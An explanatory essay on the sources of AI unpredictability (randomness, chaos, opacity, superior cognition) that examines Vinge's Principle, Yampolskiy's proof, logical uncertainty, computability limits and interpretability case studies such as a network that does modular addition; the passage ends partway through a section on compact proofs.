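# What full transparency would and would not let us predict about an AI system

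## Four reasons an AI system's actions can be hard to predict

Engineers want to know what an AI system will do before they connect it to anything that matters, and a court that has to assign blame for an accident may ask whether anyone could have foreseen it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field on the subject, gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. In that case, whether anyone could have foreseen the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. Prediction is hard for several reasons, so a good view of the inside of a system might not be enough to tell us what it will do next. The common explanation, that nobody can read what happens inside a modern AI system, covers only one of them.

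An AI system's actions can be hard to predict even when people understand how it works. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers wrote it by hand and knew what its parts were for and by what standard it chose between moves, but they still could not foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, explains that anyone who could foresee them could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

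The other system is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the usual design, in which the network takes in the pixel values of an image, layers of simple connected units pick out features, and the network outputs a digit. A training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers over a large set of example images until the answers came out right, and nobody wrote a rule for telling a 4 from a 9. The people who ran that procedure can print all of those numbers but can't say what most of them mean. Still, anyone who sees a clearly written 7 knows what the network will answer.

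Those internal numbers are of two kinds, weights and activations. Weights describe the connections between the network's units. They are set during training and usually stay the same afterwards. Activations are the numbers the units produce as the network processes a particular input, such as an image or a question, so they change with each input. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, can have billions or even trillions of weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that these weights start at random values and that an algorithm adjusts them slightly after each attempt to guess the next word of a text. Researchers can read all the weights and record the activations, but the numbers alone don't explain what the network does and are little help in predicting its answer to a new question.

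Many recent language models, called reasoning models, also leave a record in the form of intermediate text that they write before answering or acting. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary words, so a person can read it without special tools, but being readable doesn't establish how much of the model's actual computation it reflects.

### Randomness, chaos, opacity, superior cognition

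Randomness is the simplest source of unpredictability. Someone who knows everything about an ideal fair die can still expect to guess only one roll in six correctly. (A real die is arguably a case of chaos.) Whether more information would help depends on where the randomness comes from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), imagined a chess computer with a radium "randomizer", and no information would let anyone predict physical chance of that sort before the event. Ordinary software usually produces its "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone with the seed and the procedure can reproduce every draw. Language models often pick each word by a draw of this kind from the words to which the network gives a high probability.

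In a chaotic system, tiny unmeasured differences grow until they determine the outcome. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. Twelve hits multiply it by roughly 240 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. An instrument five times as precise would let us predict only one more bounce. Only perfectly precise measurement would remove the uncertainty, and the same group's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that this is impossible in our universe because heat and quantum effects blur the smallest scales.

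For AI, chaos matters mostly outside the computer. Dennett pointed out that in a digital machine quantum-level disturbances would cancel out instead of building up, so the same program in the same state gives the same result. But small disturbances can build up in the markets or weather an agent acts on. Chaos also affects training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) lists sensitivity to starting conditions among the reasons researchers struggle to understand how a network learns. This makes it hard to explain how the weights formed, but someone who already has the finished weights faces a different problem, which is discussed next.

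An AI system is opaque when people cannot say what its internal numbers or steps mean, even if they can record them. Knowing what they mean would remove the opacity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) stresses that trained networks are opaque to experts as well as users. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take him decades to give a satisfying account of why it did not answer "banana". By contrast, the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could probably explain why quite quickly.

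A system can also be opaque to one person and readable to another. In 1950, Alan Turing described a small program of his on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. The program was simple, and someone with its listing could have predicted the replies. A trained network has no author who could provide an annotated listing.

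The remaining reason is superior cognition, meaning that the system reasons better than the person trying to predict it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves unaided. More information about the system may not help, because the predictor needs to either reason as well as the system does or have a machine do the reasoning. Turing described a modest version of this problem when he wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he did "not do sufficient calculation" to know what to expect.

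Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system less competent than a person overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of the problem that people handle badly. This kind of unpredictability therefore depends on whether the system finds things in the task at hand that the observer would not have found. Overall superiority in intelligence is at best a rough guide to that.

Superior cognition is easy to confuse with randomness, because in both cases an observer can only assign probabilities to the possible moves. A thought experiment in Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty shows how they differ. Suppose a human playing chess against Deep Blue writes down, at every turn, how likely each of its legal moves seems. If there are twenty and the human has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5 per cent. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using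 exactly those probabilities. The human's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but the forecast for the end of the game is very different. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the human should expect to do worse than before, since Deep Blue has probably found something good that the human missed. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a bad one, and the human should expect to win sooner.

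Statisticians have an older division, between aleatory uncertainty (chance in the thing itself) and epistemic uncertainty (something the observer does not know). *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found in interviews that users of AI systems seem to make similar distinctions unprompted; one expected a system to become more predictable as they used it more. The older division is too coarse for the question of transparency because it groups opacity and superior cognition together as "epistemic", and the two need different remedies. A perfect guide to the meaning of every number in a system would end opacity, but a weaker reasoner might still be just as unable to anticipate the system's next move.

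### Readable and predictable are different properties

Some readable systems are predictable and others are not, and the same is true of opaque systems, so opacity cannot be the only thing that makes a system unpredictable.

| | Next action predictable | Next action unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A noughts-and-crosses program | A hand-written chess engine |
| **Opaque** | A handwritten-digit classifier | A frontier AI agent |

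Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a person to work out the best reply to every move. Even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the game, so a program can't surprise them with better play. When two moves are equally good, they have to look up the program's tie-breaking rule, which is written in its code.

The chess engine is just as readable but far less predictable. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. One could still, in principle, work out the program's reply by following its instructions step by step, but nobody could do this during a game.

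People can predict the digit classifier's answer by looking at the picture, without examining the network, because they recognize digits easily themselves. This works less well for a smudge halfway between a 4 and a 9, so the classifier's predictability is a matter of degree.

A frontier AI agent is one of the most capable current language models, which people equip with tools and leave to carry out a task over many steps. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls large language models opaque both in practice and in principle, and adds that this opacity can make them unpredictable for users. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the unpredictability comes from opacity. On tasks where the agent also reasons better than its user, its better reasoning is a second cause, and users can't tell from surprising behaviour alone which cause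 is responsible.

Other writers also distinguish predictability from understandability. Holland Michel (2020) does so in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a more detailed version, using the example of six self-driving systems that all score 62.5 per cent on average. For one of them, a simple curve fitted to a single feature, how winding the road is, predicts fairly well where it will do badly, without anyone having to examine the system's internals.

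The two properties are still related. Reading a system can help someone predict it, and much AI safety research is based on that hope. The table shows only that one property can't substitute for the other.

### Levels of transparency and moments of prediction

People who disagree about whether we can predict what AI systems will do by looking inside them often mean different kinds of looking, or predictions made at different times. Much of the disagreement goes away once they specify which kind of looking and what time they mean.

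Transparency has three levels. At the level of recording, people can store every number in the system. At the level of meaning, they also know what each number or step stands for. At the level of timely reading, they can read the steps soon enough to act on them. Full transparency, in the idealised sense, requires all three for every internal step, with the reading done before the system acts.

Byrnes was responding to a dispute that came from confusing the first two levels. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had argued in an essay that AI systems are "white boxes", unlike human brains, because people can inspect and modify everything inside them. Others replied that neural networks are plainly black boxes. Byrnes observed that both sides should be able to accept that anyone who trains a language model can view any of its billions of weights and activations, and that explaining a single output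 might still take decades. He asked people to drop both terms. "White-box" does have a settled use in auditing, however. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box access" for access to such things as weights and activations. This access is at the level of recording. It lets auditors run stronger tests than questions and answers alone would allow, but they may still not understand what the weights and activations mean. An explanation that took decades would reach the level of meaning, but far too late for timely reading.

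Predictions can likewise be made at different times. Someone might try to predict a system's action before it has reasoned about the case, or read off its choice after it has chosen but before it acts. Explaining an action afterward is not strictly prediction, although people often count it as evidence that a system is predictable. *Public Constitutional AI* repeats a description of Deep Blue as transparent, with decisions that its designers later understood easily. This is compatible with Dennett's remark that designers could not predict their chess computers, because the description concerns understanding decisions after they were made.

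A reader's comment under Arbital's page on Vinge's Principle confuses predicting a move before the reasoning has happened with reading it afterward. The reader asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by running all of its computations by hand on paper. We could, given an enormous amount of time, but we would then have carried out the reasoning ourselves and would be reading a finished choice. Vinge's Principle is about predicting the move without going through that process. Someone who only wants to be able to stop a bad move may need only the finished choice, provided they get it before the machine acts.

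When an agent works through a long task, an observer can revise the forecast at every step. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a robot's predictability by counting the ways in which, as far as the human observer can tell, the plan might still continue towards the robot's goal after the steps taken so far. Fewer continuations make the plan more predictable, so a robot meant to be predictable should choose next steps that reduce their number. This measure seems sensible for a robot that tidies a kitchen, but it depends on what the observer thinks the robot might do. If a system plans better than the observer, the observer may not have counted the continuation it is actually following.

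## Why knowing the program does not give you its moves

Someone with the full listing of a chess program has everything that settles its reply to a given position. They may still have no idea what the reply will be. The argument behind Vinge's Principle asks what they could do if they did know:

1. Suppose a person can name, without help and before the clock runs out, the move the program would make in any position.
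2. Whenever it is their turn at a board, they can play the move they predict the program would make in their place.
3. Their moves will then be the program's moves, so they will play at least as well as the program.
4. But the program plays better than they do.
5. So they cannot name its move in every position.

The argument only rules out predicting every move correctly. Anyone can predict the program's move when only one is legal, and the argument doesn't limit how often a weak player can guess correctly the rest of the time, short of always. A person can predict most of the program's moves and still play badly. If they guessed right nine times in ten and played their guesses, they would differ from the program on about four moves in a forty-move game, and one bad move can lose a game of chess.

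Playing as well as the program wouldn't be enough to predict it, either. Two equally strong players often choose different moves, and an exact forecast would also have to include the program's mistakes.

### From fiction to chess

The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In remarks printed in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes, Vinge recalled trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge took this as advice to keep such characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. An author would have to be as clever as such a character to work out what it would really do.

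Authors can cheat to some extent when they write characters smarter than themselves. They can plant a useful object three chapters early, choose only puzzles the character can solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. They can also take their time. Arbital reports the novelist Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Someone predicting a real machine can't choose the puzzles or decree what works, so extra time is the only one of these tricks they can use. The main objection to Vinge's Principle depends on that extra time.

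Vinge's own claim was much broader than the one that now bears his name. He thought that once greater-than-human intelligence arrived, the world would pass beyond human understanding. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to discuss the problem in a series of short essays in October 2008. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what it could mean for a weak player like himself to believe that Garry Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky would guess the same move for both men in any position, because he could only look for the best move he could see. He answered that the belief is about the outcome of the game. He considers a Kasparov win more likely than a draw or a win for Mr. G, but his guesses about individual moves don't reflect that.

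The Arbital pages then narrowed the claim by excluding games in which perfect play is within reach and applying it only to people predicting without machine aid. They also reject the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. The remaining claim covers only exact moves, so it is much easier to defend than a claim about the whole future.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to make the claim general again in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as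 smarter than any person.

The weak point in the proof is the step from predicting decisions to being as smart as the system that makes them. Someone with the chess engine Stockfish on a phone can find out what another copy with the same settings will play, and can win games by playing those moves. That doesn't make the person as good at chess as Stockfish, because it is the person and the phone together that play that well. For the proof to work, the prediction has to come from the person's own thinking.

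The step also depends on which decisions the person can predict. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence trying to add two and two correctly will say four. If engineers have managed to build one that always stops when someone presses a button, anyone can predict that too. These predictions don't take great intelligence, because a much less intelligent system would do the same things. For the step to work, the person has to predict the decisions in which greater intelligence makes a difference. Yampolskiy's word "consistently" probably covers this, although the proof as he wrote it refers only to accurately predicting decisions.

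With those conditions and a time limit added, I see no errors left in the proof, but it is now the chess argument with "superintelligence" in place of "program". Its certainty comes from the definition of superintelligence, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular AI system is smarter than its users, or at which tasks.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from the proof. Someone who can't predict a chess program's move can still know that it will be legal if the program chooses only from a list of legal moves. More generally, we can know something about every action a system could take without knowing which one it will take. Arbital makes the same point about an agent that designs its own successor. The designer has to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will see, think or do,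 so it must base its approval on claims about what will be true whatever the successor does. It is a separate question whether anyone can establish a useful claim of this kind for a real AI system, and the answer depends partly on general limits on analysing programs.

### Working through the code by hand

The strongest objection to the principle, from the reader's comment on Arbital's page, is that anyone can work through the program on paper and arrive at its move without being any good at chess. The reader also doubted that Deep Blue is "more intelligent" than us at all, because people can do whatever the computer does, only more slowly.

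The objection is right that no single instruction is beyond a patient clerk. The clerk would need a lot of patience, though. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions per second. A tournament clock allows about three minutes for a move, so the calculation for one move is

200,000,000 × 180 = 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions.

A clerk who evaluated one position every second, without sleeping, would need about 1,140 years. A forty-move game would take more than 45,000 years.

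One second per position is also a generous assumption. IBM also reports a speed of 11.38 billion arithmetic operations per second, or about 57 per position. A person doing one operation a second would need about 65,000 years to work out a single move. A million clerks, each evaluating one position a second, could get through the 36 billion positions in ten hours if they could divide the work perfectly. But they would in effect be acting as a slow computer, and none of them would have foreseen the move.

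The argument needs only that Deep Blue plays better than the person in the time available, and speed is enough for that, even if the reader doubts that speed counts as intelligence. That doubt would matter if Deep Blue had to reach conclusions that a person could never reach, however patient. Niven's remark about authors suggests that some differences in intelligence are more than differences in speed, since he thought superhumanly intelligent characters remained very hard to write even with months to spare. But a difference in speed alone is enough to prevent someone from forecasting the exact move before the machine plays it, unless some understanding of the program shortens the work.

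### Running a copy

Someone who wanted to predict Deep Blue's next move would run the same program on another machine rather than work through it by hand. If the second machine were faster, the prediction would come early enough to be useful. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, which is about prediction without machine aid.

Running a copy of the program shows only which move it will make. Someone who learns this way that the program is about to sacrifice its queen can explain the sacrifice no better than if they had watched the real program make it. If a pawn were one square further forward, they would have to run the copy again to find out whether the program would still sacrifice the queen.

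The copy also has to receive the same inputs as the real system. Suppose Deep Blue is playing White. Before the game, one run of the copy gives its first move. Its second move depends on Black's reply, and Black has twenty legal replies, so preparing for all of them takes twenty runs. If Black has roughly twenty choices every time, covering Black's first ten moves takes about 10¹³ runs, or around 60 million years on one machine at three minutes per run. The forecaster can avoid nearly all of this work by waiting for each of Black's moves and then running the copy once, but this predicts only Deep Blue's next move.

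A chess program is easier to predict than an AI agent that reads web pages and messages from strangers. The agent has far more than twenty possible inputs at each step, and what it does at one step affects what it reads at the next. To reproduce its behavior exactly, a person would also have to reproduce those web pages and messages, including how they change in response to the agent. Smaller requirements include the random seed, if the agent chooses its words at random, and matching hardware, if a timer cuts off its computation.

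So the principle is about what a person can foresee unaided in the time available. It limits anyone who hopes to understand a system well enough to predict its behavior in their head, but it is a much weaker limit on an engineer with a spare computer and a good record of the inputs.

### Logical uncertainty

A person who knows the rules of chess, a chess program's code and the arrangement of the pieces has all the facts that determine the program's next move. Further measurements or experiments would add nothing. The person still doesn't know the move because nobody has done the calculation yet. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which means being unsure what follows from facts one already has.

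The gap between knowing a system's rules and knowing what they produce isn't peculiar to AI. Someone who hasn't looked up the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi can sensibly give a one in ten probability that it is a 7, even though the digit is fixed. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, describes chess in these terms. The rules determine an enormous structure of possible games, and no player, including Stockfish, has worked out all of it. A stronger player is one who knows more truths about that structure.

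Textbook probability theory requires anyone who is certain of some facts to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. Someone who is sure of the program's code and the position should therefore give its actual move a probability of 1 and every other move 0. Meeting this requirement in every case would take what philosophers call logical omniscience, which no person or computer has. To justify giving a queen sacrifice a 5 per cent probability when we know the code, we need a different account of what makes a probability reasonable.

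*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long-running computations, and revises them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the standard the algorithm has to meet by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share.

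Suppose the reasoner prices the statement "the program will recapture" in a long series of positions where the program has just lost a piece. If the reasoner keeps the price at 5 cents but the program recaptures 60 per cent of the time, a trader who always buys will pay 5 cents and collect 60 on average. After a thousand positions the trader will be about 550 dollars ahead, and the profits can keep growing without limit. Roughly, a reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently (in "polynomial time", which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem). To meet the standard, the reasoner therefore has to move its price towards 60 cents.

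A reasoner of this kind can learn patterns in a program's outputs long before it could compute them. *Logical Induction* shows that when the outputs look random, the reasoner learns to use suitable statistical averages, such as one in ten for a digit of pi. This explains how an estimate of 5 per cent can be well founded, but it doesn't tell us which move the program will make. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so any single probability can be badly off. It also covers only regularities that an efficient strategy could exploit, which probably excludes a deep queen sacrifice.

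Good calibration is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows nothing about the program can give each of twenty legal moves a 5 per cent chance and be well calibrated, since exactly one of the twenty will happen. A better forecaster is also calibrated, but puts more probability on the moves the program then plays.

### The same odds from two different players

Logical uncertainty also explains how RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from a human's forecasts of Deep Blue, can look the same as Deep Blue on every turn and still play much worse. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

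Suppose the machine has two moves worth considering. A quiet move gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning. The other move sacrifices the queen. The human thinks the sacrifice is almost certainly a blunder that would leave the machine with a 5 per cent chance of winning. But they allow one chance in twenty that it works for reasons too deep for them to see, in which case the machine would win 95 per cent of the time. Averaging over the two possibilities, the human gives the machine a 9.5 per cent chance of winning if it sacrifices the queen.

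Deep Blue can calculate far enough to determine whether the sacrifice works, and plays it only if it does. So the human gives a 5 per cent probability to Deep Blue playing it. RandomBlue plays the sacrifice with that same probability, whether or not it works. The same strong engine finishes the game in both cases, so the comparison covers only this move.

| The human's estimate | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
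|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sacrifice | 5% | 5% |
| Machine's chance of winning, before it moves | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Machine's chance of winning, after the sacrifice | 95% | 9.5% |
| Machine's chance of winning, after the quiet move | 60% | 60% |

The sacrifice moves the human's estimate in opposite directions for the two programs because only Deep Blue's choice depends on whether the sacrifice works. The human therefore learns something about the position when Deep Blue plays it. RandomBlue's choice depends on a random draw, so it doesn't change the human's opinion of the sacrifice. If Deep Blue plays the quiet move instead, the human learns that the sacrifice was unsound and lowers their estimate from 61.8 to 60 per cent. Arbital makes the general point that seeing what a strong player chose also changes what we should think of the moves it passed over.

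If the human had enough computing power to work out whether the sacrifice works, they would know whether Deep Blue will play it. They still couldn't predict RandomBlue's move if it kept its old odds. If someone rebuilt RandomBlue from the human's improved forecasts, it would play Deep Blue's moves. RandomBlue is a weaker player only because the human whose forecasts it uses can't see far enough ahead. The clearest way I know to separate superior cognition from randomness is that more reasoning by the observer would remove the uncertainty that comes from superior cognition but not the uncertainty of a fair draw.

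All of this assumes that the human knows which player they are facing. If they think it equally likely to be either one, a queen sacrifice doesn't help them decide, since both play it 5 per cent of the time. They would put the machine's chances at about 52 per cent, halfway between the chances they would give each player, and would have to watch the rest of the game to find out more. People who supervise AI systems are often in this position. An odd action may come from a system that has seen further than they have or from one that has made a mistake, and they can't tell which from the oddness alone.

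This also counts against a measure of unpredictability that Yampolskiy proposes, "Bayesian surprise", which is how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs, regardless of direction. He adds as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the two parties. In the example, the sacrifice shifts the human's estimate by 33 points when Deep Blue plays it and by 48 points when RandomBlue does. On these numbers, the random player is more surprising, even though it has no intelligence of its own.

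### Where the principle does not apply

Vinge's Principle does not apply where the observer already knows perfect play, as most adults do in noughts and crosses. According to Arbital, the exception covers domains that are extremely simple and sufficiently closed, so that no play can be better than the play we already know. The observer has to know the perfect play, so it isn't enough that such play exists or that a machine has found it. Computer scientists have solved draughts, meaning that they have worked out how to play it without ever losing, but a person who hasn't learned the solution will still fail to foresee a perfect program's choices.

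The principle also does not rule out partial prediction. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can guess that a strong program won't leave itself open to mate on the next move if it can avoid it. That guess will almost always be right, but being able to make it doesn't make someone a strong player.

The same holds for much larger claims. In 1993 Vinge wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and Yampolskiy quotes two replies to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the wall was opaque. He thought it possible to predict, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His forecast is bold and may be wrong, but the unpredictability of a smarter mind's exact actions is not a reason to dismiss it. Michael Nielsen more modestly suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude.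 If no chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, then a superintelligence can't do it with chemical reactions either.

Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance. He claims that their accuracy has a limit, which is most restrictive for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar situations. That seems right to me, but neither his proof nor the chess argument shows where the limit is. Vinge's Principle, for example, is consistent with a forecaster being right 99 times in 100 or only once in 100.

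## When understanding a system shortens the calculation

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. Someone who notices that they form 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001 (1 and 1,000, 2 and 999, and so on) can instead multiply 500 by 1,001 to get 500,500. The general formula, n(n + 1)/2, takes hardly more work for a million numbers than for a thousand.

Rule 30 is also a very simple program, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it. It works on a row of black and white cells and produces a new row at each step. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Suppose we start with a single black cell and want the colour of the middle cell after 1,000 steps. Following the rule means working out a million cells,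 and the colours in the middle column look random. In 2019 the physicist Stephen Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth middle cell must take work at least proportional to n.

Someone who has a chess program's source code only needs to do the calculation to predict its moves, as the discussion of logical uncertainty showed. How much understanding the program would shorten that calculation depends on whether the program is more like the sum, which has a shortcut, or Rule 30, which has no known shortcut.

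### Three general limits

Henry Rice published a proof in 1953 that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the word "launch". To find out whether any given program finishes, they could write a second program that runs the first with its output switched off and then prints "launch". The second program prints the word only if the first one finishes, so the checker would settle that question too. But Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can settle it for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

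A developer can select models for a behavioural property without a perfect checker, by using one that sometimes returns "don't know" and discarding every model that gets that result. This weakens an argument in AI safety that uses this theorem against interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. The argument is that interpretability tools can't in general select models for a behavioural property, because no method can decide such properties even with access to the mechanism. It includes the caveat that we may be able to check a feature of the mechanism that implies the behaviour. For example, a program with no means of sending data over a network won't send any, and we can confirm this without a general theory of programs.

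Rice's theorem also depends on programs that can run forever. One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps. If the input length is limited, there are finitely many inputs, and running the network on all of them would settle any question about its answers. With 50,000 possible words and inputs of 1,000 words, that would take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ runs. This is far too much computation to carry out, but Rice's theorem doesn't address that kind of limit. An agent that keeps notes, runs other programs and has no fixed stopping point is closer to what the theorem covers.

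The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems take more time to solve than others, whatever the method. For example, a computer can solve some problems in a number of steps that grows as n³, where n is the length of the input, but no method can solve them in a number that grows only as n². The proof constructs a program that reads another program's listing, runs that other program with the listing as input for a limited time, and gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within the limit can match the constructed program on every input, because the two give different answers when the input is the first program's own listing. For much the same reason, nobody can build a predictor that is right about every program and always faster than running it.

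The contrary program is designed specifically to defeat predictors, so the theorem doesn't tell us whether a useful program has a shortcut. The theorem also concerns problems with inputs of unlimited size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play perfect chess on an n × n board grows exponentially with n. Their result doesn't settle how hard ordinary chess is, because an 8 × 8 board has finitely many positions and a table could in principle hold the best move for each.

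Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is closer to what people worry about with AI. A system is computationally irreducible if no method can work out its future state without doing roughly as much computation as the system does. Wolfram conjectured that many systems are irreducible, including some with very simple rules, but there is no general test for whether a particular system is. Even an irreducible system can have predictable features. Starting from a single black cell, Rule 30's pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, and both end cells are always black. We can therefore work out from the rule that the pattern will be 2,001 cells wide after 1,000 steps, with a black cell at each end, without knowing the cells in between.

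These three results rule out a method that works on every system, so any shortcut for a particular neural network has to come from something special about that network. None of them proves that the network can't be analysed.

### Park's argument about agents

In 2022 Peter S. Park argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that an advanced AI agent in its environment will probably be irreducible. If so, the most efficient way to predict the agent would be to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and its internal data would offer no shortcut. Park borrows his case from Beckage and colleagues, who thought ecosystems irreducible because nobody can list in advance which features of a niche will matter, because the communities are complex, and because they can produce new kinds of state, such as new niches. He considers biological systems the best available comparison for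 large neural networks and expects the same factors to apply. He treats the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain, as a warning.

The analogy is weaker for the network than for its surroundings. New niches and unforeseeable features of the environment make it hard to predict what state an agent will be in after a month of dealing with people, but they make it much less hard to work out what the network does with a given kind of input. AI researchers can also record every weight, which neuroscientists can't do for a brain. Park answers that better access doesn't remove irreducibility. That's true if the network is irreducible, but that is the point in dispute.

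Park does allow for coarse predictions. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and he thinks safety plans should rest on simple models of that kind, for example by limiting the actions an agent can take. A reader, Erik, replied that interpretability might also supply coarse predictions. Nobody can predict the exact moves of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers found that an unfamiliar network searched over moves and strongly preferred winning positions, they could guess, before seeing it play, that it played well. Park agreed that detailed predictions are out of reach and said he was "not completely pessimistic" about coarse ones.

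Neither of them had a worked example in which looking inside a network saved computation. Such an example is most likely to involve many inputs, since running a network on one input usually takes little computation, but running it on every input it might receive takes a lot.

### A network that adds on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 came to 37. The network was a one-layer transformer (the design behind today's language models) with more than 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on them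 too.

The researchers found that the trained network adds by rotation:

1. It represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, by storing the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. This gives the point for *a* + *b*. A full turn ends where it began, so the subtraction of 113 happens by itself.
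3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and gives the answer with the highest total.

Using only one value of *k* would leave too little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five values counted equally, that wrong answer would total about 1.4 and the right one 5.

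The researchers checked this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made the network perform much worse, but removing everything else reduced its error score by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with simple formulas, which raised the error score by only 3 per cent and didn't affect accuracy.

Anyone who accepts the account can predict the network's answer to a new pair with one addition and at most one subtraction. But the formulas only approximate the network, and the researchers could confirm its accuracy by running every pair. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network does only one simple task.

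People have since extended the method to related tasks. Networks that multiply on a clock face had seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool used to analyze them. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore only requires adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When researchers describe each number by its exponent, they find that the network is doing addition and that only a few frequencies matter. For years it had seemed that this network might have no simple description, so failing to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists.

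*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that does addition with images. But success with one network doesn't guarantee success with the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings produced different circuits for the same addition task. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which it offers as hard cases for anyone trying to understand networks completely.

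### Understanding, proof length and guarantees

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much work an explanation saves. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times more weight for each step up in value, then copies the number with the most weight.

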